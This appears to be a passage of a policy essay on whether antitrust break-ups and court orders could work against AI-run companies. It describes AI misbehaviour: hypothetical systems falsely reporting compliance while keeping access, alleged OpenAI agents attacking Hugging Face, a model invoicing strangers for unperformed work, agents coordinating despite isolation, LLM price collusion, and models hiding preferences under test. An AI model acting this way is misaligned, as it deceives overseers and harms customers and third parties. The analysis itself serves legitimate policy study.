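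The economist Felix Poege studied the break-up's effects using the way the zones had cut across the company's laboratories. In *Competition and Innovation* (2022), he measured how concentrated pre-war patenting was in each of 135 chemical technologies, first treating IG Farben as one company and then as the separate companies it later became. He used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. If IG Farben had 60 percent of the patents in a technology, it would contribute 3,600 points (60²). Three successors with 20 percent each would contribute 1,200 (3 × 20²), so the break-up would reduce the index by 2,400.

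The size of this reduction varied widely across technologies. The index would have fallen by more than 4,300 points in indigo dyes, where IG Farben had about three-quarters of the patents, but by fewer than 150 in drug development. Poege could therefore check whether patenting grew more in technologies with larger reductions.

By his estimate, a technology with a reduction of 200 points gained 77 percent more patents than one with no reduction, or about 36 extra patents a year. Most of the increase came from German companies that had never belonged to IG Farben, though its successors also patented more than before. The average quality of new patents fell at first, so some of the early increase probably came from minor ideas, but quality recovered within a few years.

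The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the war, the occupation and the division of Germany also changed the chemical industry in many ways. The result held up when Poege allowed for bombing damage, the dismantling of factories and the loss of the East. The timing also supports his finding, since patenting in the more divided technologies pulled ahead only after 1952, years after most of the other shocks.

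The break-up seems to have increased competition too. Ederer (2021), discussing an early version of the study, noted that more suppliers entered the market and prices fell. But the successors did not compete as hard as they could have. They kept to some of their traditional specialities, and every IG Farben stockholder had received shares in all of them, so the companies had a reason not to hurt each other.

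Innovation increased anyway. In a later version of the study, Poege (2025) attributes the increase to the successors doing more research once they were separate, and to other companies then learning from it. He rejects competition for customers as the explanation. If he is right, dividing control of the laboratories was enough to produce more ideas, even though ownership stayed much the same.

### How long the companies stayed apart

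IG Farben's successors kept roughly the same structure until 1970, and BASF and Bayer are still separate companies.

Most of Standard's large successors eventually merged, but much later than Rockefeller's critics had feared. Standard Oil of New York joined with Vacuum Oil, another successor, in 1931, and the combined company later became Mobil. Standard Oil of New Jersey became Exxon. Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999 as ExxonMobil, after regulators made them sell nearly 2,500 filling stations. BP bought the successors based in Ohio and Indiana. Standard Oil of California became Chevron, which bought Standard's old rivals Gulf and Texaco.

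None of these companies came close to regaining Standard's share of American refining. By 1999 they also faced much larger rivals abroad, including state oil companies such as Saudi Arabia's.

The telephone companies recombined much faster. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the way for the regional companies to sell long-distance service, and they soon began to buy each other. Southwestern Bell bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. It bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, then bought BellSouth in 2006. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997, became Verizon in 2000 and bought MCI in 2006. The seventh regional company, US West, merged with Qwest, a newer long-distance company.

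Within 23 years of the break-up, mergers had left two companies owning six of the seven regional groups, along with AT&T's long-distance business and its most famous challenger. Few households lost a choice of local telephone company, because the regional companies had rarely competed for the same customers. By then many people could also use a mobile phone or get telephone service from a cable company. But the mergers undid much of the separation between local and long-distance service that Baxter had fought for.

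The separation between telephone service and equipment lasted, although the government had let AT&T keep Western Electric. In 1996 AT&T chose to spin off its equipment business and most of Bell Laboratories as a new company, Lucent. The regional companies were about to compete with AT&T in long distance and did not want to buy equipment from a rival.

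## Whom a court order would bind in a company run by AI

In the American break-ups, the companies' own people did most of the work of dividing them. Standard Oil's directors distributed the shares, and AT&T's managers drew up the plan to split the company. A judge could have fined or jailed them for contempt of court if they had refused.

Managers can be held in contempt even when the order names only the company. On the day the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, it also ruled against Christopher Wilson, a telegraph company's president, who was in custody for refusing to give a grand jury the company's letter books. The Court said an order to a corporation is in effect "a command to those who are officially responsible for the conduct of its affairs".

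Judges still use the threat of criminal charges to enforce their orders. In April 2025 a federal judge in California held Apple in contempt for evading her order to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. She also asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges against the company and one of its vice-presidents. The evidence showed that another executive had urged Apple to obey. Human managers often disagree like this, and those who object can become witnesses.

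The argument that break-ups would still work therefore rests first on the premise that a person in the company can carry out the order and has something to lose by refusing. No judge can jail an AI system or damage its standing among its neighbours. The system might still obey if it expected to be shut down for refusing, but a judge could not count on that without knowing its aims.

### Three kinds of AI-controlled entity

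An AI-controlled entity could be an ordinary company whose human directors approve what its AI systems decide. It could also be a company or other legal entity with no human in control. Or it could be a group of AI systems that act without a legal entity.

If a company has human directors, they hold its legal powers even if they have not rejected an AI recommendation in years. A judge can therefore still order them to sell a division and jail them if they refuse.

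The directors may be unable to do what a judge orders. The Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. Rylander* (1983) that people who prove they cannot obey an order have a defence to civil contempt. Suppose the directors tell the AI systems to hand half the company's data centres to a new owner, and the systems report that they have done so but secretly keep their own access. A judge could jail the directors for refusing to try, but probably not for failing to control systems they did not understand. Contempt therefore works on such a company only while its directors can check what the AI systems do and replace them.

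### How a company could have no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law already allows a company with no human in control. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he proposed doing this with a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, set most of its rules in a contract called the operating agreement.

Suppose a programmer wants her trading software to run a company without her. She registers an LLC with herself as the only member, signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the software decides, and transfers the software and some money to the company. She then resigns as a member. Bayern argues that the company would still exist and could own property, sign contracts and sue people. The operating agreement would still require it to follow the software, and nobody would have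 the power to change the agreement.

Under this plan, the LLC is the legal person, and the software controls it without ever becoming a legal person itself. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) points out that the software does not even have to be clever.

The model LLC statute, which many states have followed, is one obstacle because it dissolves any LLC that goes 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Another version of the plan uses two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so both always have a member.

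The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes Bayern's reading of the law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). The model statute gives critics a good argument, because it defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and it is hard to see how such an agreement could keep governing a company with no members. Other critics expect judges to block the plan because it is too unlike anything the law has dealt with, or because they fear what the machines might do. Bayern rejects these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). No American court appears to have settled the question.

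Bayern also thinks critics attach too much importance to an LLC having no members. On an Oxford University law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether a memberless LLC really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. The difference matters little for everyday control of the company, but a great deal to a court trying to enforce an order. A judge can order a member to sign a document and jail one who refuses, however little power the operating agreement gives that member. A programmer who wanted to keep her company beyond a court's reach would therefore have good reason to leave it with no members.

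### Would a ban on such companies work?

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted that Bayern's plan could work and was alarmed by it. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to punish is most useful. A company would also give the software a legal identity, so it could do business and build up wealth without revealing that no human was in charge.

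*Algorithmic Entities* identifies four features of company law that would make these companies hard to suppress:

- Software can lawfully have sole control of an LLC, and of most types of company in other countries.
- A company can quickly move its registration to another jurisdiction.
- Governments, especially in the United States, often cannot tell who controls the companies they register.
- Jurisdictions compete for registrations, so one that banned software control would lose business to others that allowed it.

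Standard Oil took advantage of the same competition when it moved to New Jersey in 1899. Courts also generally apply the law of a company's home jurisdiction to its internal governance, under the internal affairs doctrine. Bayern concludes that if one jurisdiction permits companies without human controllers, such companies can probably operate in others too.

Some later events support LoPucki. In 2021 Wyoming began registering LLCs managed partly by software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Tennessee and Utah soon passed similar laws. In 2021 Congress also tried to reduce secrecy by requiring most companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

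Argentina's government has proposed a "non-human corporation", which AI agents could run without any human shareholders. But according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative to sign documents, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reported that the governing party revived the bill in a Senate committee in August. Experts quoted in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (Pessarini, 2026) fear that the bill would let companies escape responsibility for what their AI systems do.

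Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* examines Bayern's idea under Swiss law. Switzerland already requires a company to have at least one authorized representative who lives there, so a Swiss court would have a person to summon.

Governments could probably regulate software control of the companies that antitrust law deals with, although LoPucki thought competition between jurisdictions made such regulation "virtually impossible" for any government. New Jersey's permission did not protect Standard Oil from federal law, and Congress could require every company doing business in the United States to put a named person in charge. A small criminal business might avoid the rule by hiding, but a monopoly could not easily do so because it sells to much of the market and needs banks, suppliers and premises.

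LoPucki's worry about identity is harder to dismiss. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify at least one person who controls a company before opening an account for it, but an AI system could pay someone to fill that role. A court could punish the stand-in, who might know very little and be unable to change what the company did.

### What a court could do without a cooperative manager

A court can also act directly on a company's property and legal rights, or give orders to the businesses it depends on.

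| Tool | Human directors approve AI decisions | Legal entity with no human in control | AI systems with no legal entity | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt | Works | Nobody inside to punish | Reaches only human helpers | People who can obey and fear punishment |
| Receiver | Works | Works if the receiver gains access | No company to take over | Passwords and expertise |
| Charter cancellation | Works, but may stop the business | Removes legal rights, not the software | Nothing to cancel | The jurisdiction that registered the company |
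| Frozen accounts | Works | Works on money in banks | Works on accounts in a helper's name | Banks that obey |
| Seized servers | Works | Works | Works if police find them | Location, and no copies elsewhere |

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a judge bypass someone who refuses to transfer property. The judge can appoint another person to sign the papers, or declare that property in the court's district now belongs to someone else. A court could transfer an AI-run company's buildings this way without the company's help.

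A court can appoint a person, called a receiver, to take control of a company's property and, if necessary, run the business. In the American Tobacco case of 1911, the Supreme Court held this in reserve as one of its harsher measures. Because a receiver replaces the existing management, it matters less whether that management was human or an AI.

But the receiver must first get into the company's accounts and computers. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, someone took roughly $400 million of its cryptocurrency before the new managers could secure it. AI systems that held the passwords could move money at least as quickly. The receiver would also need people who understood the business, and a company that had relied on AI for years might not employ any.

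Cancelling a charter ends a company's right to exist as a legal entity. In Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, the attorney general can ask a court to cancel the charter of a company that has abused its powers. The court can then appoint someone to pay the company's debts and dispose of its property. Software that could own property and enforce contracts only through the company would lose both abilities, but it could keep running. Cancellation would also close the business instead of dividing it, which could harm customers who had no other supplier.

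Breaking up a company without members would pose another problem. Standard Oil and AT&T gave their stockholders shares in the new companies, but a memberless company has nobody to receive them. The court would have to sell the parts and decide who should get any money left after the creditors were paid.

Freezing accounts is more promising, because the court gives its order to the bank. The bank has human officers who could face contempt, so the order works even if the account holder ignores it. Courts can put similar pressure on cloud-computing companies and payment processors. So the first premise can hold even if nobody inside the company will obey, as long as the company needs outside businesses whose managers will. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because some issuers can freeze their own coins but nobody can freeze bitcoin without the secret key that controls it.

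Police can seize servers without anyone's consent if they know where the servers are and the country concerned cooperates. Enforcing a court order against AI systems that could resist physically would require enough force to overcome them.

### AI systems with no company

Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hides where cryptocurrency came from, is the closest existing example of software without an owner. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using it because North Korean hackers had laundered money through it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The court reasoned that nobody could own or alter the core programs, so they were not property that the law allowed the Treasury to block. The programs kept running throughout the dispute. Prosecutors had more success against people, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of the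 developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

Antitrust law would be even harder to apply, because software alone is not a person, a corporation or an association under the Sherman Act. Courts can interpret "association" broadly. In 2023 a federal judge in California entered judgment against Ooki DAO, a group that ran a trading program through online votes, after treating it as an association that a regulator could sue. The group never appeared in court, and the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. But people had cast those votes, and it's doubtful that a court could call AI systems an association if no people were involved.

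AI systems with no legal entity would also find it hard to build a monopoly. They could not openly own a factory or sue a customer who refused to pay. They could still do serious harm, but stopping them would be a job for the police or the security services, since there would be no company to break up.

### Small businesses run by AI

AI systems already run small businesses, but people and companies remain legally responsible for them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in this way, signed the lease for a café in Stockholm, then put an AI agent called Mona in charge (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). Mona advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026). If Mona had stopped paying the rent, the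 landlord could have sued Andon Labs.

At the company's San Francisco shop, an AI manager called Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

A later experiment, begun on 30 November 2026, gave the AI systems more freedom. Three leading models each started five businesses without human help, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a combined loss of $2,742. Three days is too short to show whether AI could run a large company. But the businesses operated on Andon Labs' own platform, so a court would have had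 an ordinary company, Andon Labs, to deal with.

Another test showed why it matters who controls the accounts. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the service providers blocked it. It responded by invoicing strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs then cancelled the invoices and disabled the accounts.

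### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Kentucky state legislator Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

These laws prevent an AI system from owning property or signing contracts in its own name. They also make it harder for a company to argue that its AI system is responsible for harm instead of the company. But they do not clearly prevent Bayern's plan, in which the legal person is an LLC. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer, because it would bar AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers.

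*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that legal personhood for AI would be disastrous and discusses "machine corporations" as a separate danger. Its recommendations include control by natural persons (human beings), registration, and decisions that people can read. Requiring human control would help a court more than denying personhood to AI, because the court would have someone to give orders to. That person would still need enough real control to carry them out.

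### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days in July. The defendants are two legal entities, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. The state accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public, so it did not need to decide whether an AI agent can break the law.

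California wants court orders to stop OpenAI's alleged practices, repayment of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court orders are therefore probably the greater threat, since OpenAI's executives could be held in contempt for disobeying them.

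The case also shows how much a court depends on the company for information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the state says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

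No court has ruled on these allegations. But if a company does lose control of its AI agents, ordering its executives to restrain them may not be enough. A court might instead have to order the company to stop running such agents until it could control them. The executives could still obey that order by switching off the computers.

Members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government power to act earlier. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Neither was law by early December 2026. Both depend on the government being able to identify the developer and on the developer still controlling its models.

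## Whether splitting an AI-run company would split its control

Even if a court can make an AI-run company obey, a break-up disperses power only if the separated parts then act independently. Standard Oil's successors were slow to become independent because they shared large stockholders, while AT&T's local companies soon showed independence by changing suppliers.

Suppose an AI-run company rents out computing power from its data centres, sells access to AI models and makes warehouse robots. A single AI model makes the main decisions in all three businesses. A court splits the company into a cloud company, a model company and a robotics company, with separate directors and no stockholders in common. None of the three can operate without the model, so the court lets each keep a copy.

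This division is formally stricter than the one in the Standard Oil decree, but the same model would still set prices, choose suppliers and decide which markets to enter for each company.

### Why a model is harder to divide than a refinery

A trained model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. They are stored as computer files, so anyone with access can copy them at almost no cost. A company that hands over its weights can therefore keep using its own copy, whereas it could no longer use a refinery or telephone line it had given up. A court could order the company to keep no copies, but the company could defeat the order by hiding one.

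A company that sells a model also keeps the knowledge to train another, because its engineers still know which data and methods produced it. In an AI-run company, the AI systems may have done much of that research, and each successor company would have a copy of those systems. A refiner who sells a refinery still knows how to refine oil, but to use that knowledge he would have to build a new plant, which everyone could see.

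American merger policy has dealt with a milder form of this problem. When the government allows a merger on condition that the companies sell something, it wants the buyer to become a real competitor. The Department of Justice's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020), which the department withdrew in April 2022, listed signs that a proposed sale would fail. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Issues Merger Remedies Manual*, they included letting the merging companies keep critical intangible assets, and continuing ties that leave the buyer dependent on those companies or make collusion easier. The example would show both signs, because all three companies would keep the most important intangible asset and the other two might still rent computers from the cloud company.

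However, a hidden copy is of little use without computers to run it. A model that manages a large company needs many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. A data centre is harder to hide than a copy of the weights, so a court could divide and inspect computing power more easily than the model itself.

### What a court could order

| Order | What it would achieve | What it would leave | How to check it |
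|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of data centres | Puts the computers under new owners | The seller's copy of the weights | Property records, inspections, electricity use |
| Licensing of weights | Lets rivals offer the same model | The same model, now in more companies | Licensees test the files and complain |
| Deletion of weights | Ends use of the model if no copy survives | The knowledge needed to train another | Sworn statements and searches |
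| Retraining by new owners | May make the copies behave differently | Possibly some of the old aims | Tests of how each copy decides |

Selling data centres is closest to a traditional break-up. In the example, the cloud company would own all of them and could cut off the other two successors, so the court might divide them among several buyers. A buyer could refuse to run the old model on its machines, but the seller might rent computers elsewhere, perhaps abroad.

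Licensing worked well in 1956, when other companies built new products on Bell's patents. But an AI model, unlike a patent, can make decisions. If the company's model did not share human aims, licensing its weights could put the same model in charge of more companies. Licensing better suits cases where the only worry is a lack of competitors.

Courts and regulators have already ordered companies to delete models, though not as part of breaking up a monopoly. Everalbum, which ran a photo app, trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the model. The FTC therefore ordered Everalbum in 2021 to also delete the models and algorithms it had developed with the data. A 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did the same and banned the company from using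 facial recognition in its shops for five years.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing particular training data from destroying a whole model. The difference matters because training spreads the data's influence throughout the weights. Deleting the original files may therefore leave the company's advantage intact, especially if it keeps earlier versions of the model, as *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues.

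The Everalbum and Rite Aid orders were about consumer protection. An antitrust judge would have to explain why a company should destroy a model that it might have developed lawfully and that its customers relied on. In 1911 the Supreme Court softened the Standard Oil decree to avoid interrupting the supply of oil. A judge would probably be just as reluctant to order deletion until the three companies had a replacement ready.

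Checking deletion is harder still. Both orders relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Perez explains that an outsider cannot easily confirm deletion, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a copy hard to recognize. He suggests that an agency could learn to check through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single order may lack the access and expertise. In the example, a human director might sign the statement honestly after asking the AI systems to look for copies, which would mean trusting the systems the court wanted to remove.

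Retraining would let the companies keep operating. Each new owner would keep training its copy on its own data and reward it for serving that company alone. But someone would have to verify that the copies had really changed. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), a paper on removing the effects of improperly used data, distinguishes structural methods from empirical ones. In a structural method, developers build the model so that a part can be taken out, for example by averaging several smaller models trained on different data. In an empirical method, they change the finished model and then measure how much of the old influence is left.

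Examiners would have to check a retrained copy empirically, for example by comparing how the three models decide the same cases. But a model might pass every test and keep an aim that the tests didn't cover. Replacing the model with one from another developer would give stronger assurance but cause more disruption.

### How AI sellers reach high prices without an agreement

Economists have let AI systems set prices in simulated markets to see whether they compete. An early study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

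A simulated market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows why punishment works. Each of four sellers earns 0.20 a period if they all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if they all compete. A seller that undercuts the other three earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. If the others then start competing, it earns 0.12 less in each later period than it would have at the monopoly price, so two such periods more than cancel the gain. A seller that cares about future profits therefore has a reason to keep its price high, even if it has no agreement with the others and doesn't care what happens to them.

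Q-learning programs need long training before they can do this, so some economists doubted that it would happen in practice. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar market. They told each seller to maximize its long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also an AI. The sellers could not communicate, but each saw both sellers' past prices and kept notes for its next decision.

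The researchers ran this market 21 times under each of two sets of instructions, with 300 periods per run. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. With the set that repeated that profit was the main goal, the sellers came close to the highest profit a monopolist could have made. With the other, which included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was 1.69, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the profit-focused instructions, and the average price was 1.79.

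To test why prices stayed high, they also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes, so trying to avoid a price war seems to be part of the cause.

### Do copies collude more than different models?

The sellers in these experiments mostly used the same model, as the three companies in the example would. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when sellers differ in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Using versions of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, they measured how far prices rose above the competitive level. A patient seller was instructed to maximize profit over a long period, while a short-sighted one mainly pursued immediate profit.

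| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices, one with less | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Three patient sellers reached the highest prices in the table, which is discouraging for a court that plans to create three companies. But the results also suggest ways to weaken collusion. For example, the successors could have owners with different time horizons, and the court could limit the data they share.

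Lee compared models from different developers. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in each run, with 20 runs for each of 11 combinations of models. The study measured collusion with an index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means the sellers earned no more than they would under competition, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopoly would. Markets with four copies of Anthropic's Claude scored 0.79, and four copies of Google's Gemini scored 0.72. Four copies of DeepSeek scored only 0.24. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT scored below zero, but mostly because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying.

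Mixing models did not reliably lower scores. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, the highest of any combination. Lee compared each mixed market with the average score of the same models in single-model markets, where every seller was a copy of one model. The only statistically significant drop was in the market with one seller from each developer, which scored 0.02 against an average of 0.40. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 across all runs, and the difference from single-model markets could easily be due to chance.

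Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. But the opening prices show that copies of a model can match each other closely without any contact. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers coordinated on 3.00 and stayed there, apparently because they had all started at that price. It was far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

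Two theoretical papers also examine shared models. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* finds that customers do worse when companies' predictions about them are more alike. If one company overestimates what a customer will pay, a company with the same model will probably make the same mistake, so the customer can't find a lower price there. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) considers two sellers using one model that leans towards high prices. Infrequent retraining makes collusion more likely to last, because it smooths out the chance events that might have returned the market to competition. The theory assumes that the sellers keep sharing one model, so it doesn't predict what separate owners would achieve by retraining separate copies.

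Some evidence comes from real markets too. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

### What this means for the three companies

The cloud, model and robotics companies would sell different things, so they would be more likely to stay out of each other's markets than to match each other's prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two AI sellers could each make two products but had different costs. Each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply, without being told to and without communicating. IG Farben's successors also kept to some of their traditional specialities, though they had human managers.

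The three companies might also favour each other when buying and selling, as Bell's local companies did when they bought from Western Electric. For example, the cloud company could charge the robotics company less for computing than it charged other robot makers.

The Standard Oil decree banned new agreements between the successor companies, but successors run by copies of one model might not need an agreement to coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act generally doesn't cover companies that keep prices high just by watching each other. A decree splitting an AI-run company would therefore have to go further, for example by requiring the cloud company to offer every customer the same terms. Officials expect companies to understand their own software. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," according to Fish and colleagues.

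It is unclear whether telling the models not to collude would be enough. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction lowered prices. But Lee describes another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a written ban did not reduce collusion, though outside enforcement did. The two studies used different markets and mostly different models.

The AIs running the separated companies might also coordinate by contacting each other directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents had communicated and acted together even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

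### Why the copies might drift apart

The copies would stop behaving identically once they had different owners, instructions and data. Fish and colleagues changed a few phrases in the instructions and got markedly different prices from the same model. When they gave the two sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller reminded about lower prices undercut the other and earned more. The robotics company's copy would have a similar reason to bargain hard with the cloud company's copy if its owner rewarded it only for the robotics company's profit.

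The pricing experiments are also weak evidence that copies share aims. A seller can keep its price high purely to protect its own profit, as human managers do. If copies colluded out of loyalty to each other, they should collude more than unrelated models do. Lee found no clear difference overall, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

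These results suggest that the three companies might behave like ordinary companies that are good at avoiding price wars. That would be bad for customers, but it would not mean that one mind still controlled all three. The experiments can't rule out that more worrying possibility, because they never gave a seller the chance to help a copy of itself at its own company's expense.

### An experiment that could decide

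Researchers could test for this directly. Suppose a model runs a simulated cloud company and is told to maximize its profit. The company has one spare data centre. The robotics company offers $10 million a year for it, and a rival robot maker that is just as reliable offers $12 million. A model that serves only its owner should accept the rival's offer.

The researchers would repeat the choice with a different model making the lower offer each time: an exact copy of the seller, a copy retrained by another owner, or an unrelated model of similar ability. They would also vary whether the seller was told which model was making the offer. If the seller gave up $2 million only for copies, separate ownership would not have divided control. If it treated copies and unrelated models the same way, the second premise would look much stronger. The results for retrained copies would show whether retraining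 works as a remedy.

A model that recognized the test might hide its preference, so the researchers would need to make the choice look like routine business. Records from a real break-up would be harder to fake. After the AT&T break-up, the local companies' equipment purchases showed that their managers had begun to act independently. A court could require the three companies to report the offers they rejected as well as those they accepted. If the companies kept rejecting better offers from outsiders in order to deal with each other, the court could order them to replace their copies with models from different developers.

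## State dependence, political influence, delay and force

A court can order an AI-run company to replace its copies of a model, but the government will reach that stage only if it can withstand the company's resistance. In the earlier cases, the government could tolerate the disruption, witnesses came forward, and no company had soldiers. Judges usually ruled before the facts had changed much from those in the complaint. An AI-controlled entity might change all of these conditions.

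### Whether the government could do without the company

In 1981 the Defense Department tried to stop the antitrust case against AT&T because the department relied on the company's network. American defence and intelligence agencies now rely on AI companies too. They have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

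Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies and the military uses to plan strikes. Officials said Claude summarized long reports for analysts and helped with planning, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and could not fire anything. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Sankar's company sells the system, but even if the real saving is much smaller, commanders would hate to lose it during a war.

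A dispute in 2026 tested this dependence. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California judge later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger in the first threat and as essential to national security in the second.

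Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label the same day, but told Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months.

The military needed that time, because replacing the Anthropic tools in use in Iran would take more than a month even to start, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Air Force Times reported that some users put off the switch and others prepared to go back to Claude once the dispute ended.

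Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, estimated in an interview with reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work, including everything on Maven, had moved to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later Sankar said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to play down any difficulty, and the move overran its six-month deadline. Still, the government had removed its main supplier of classified AI in well under a year, during a war.

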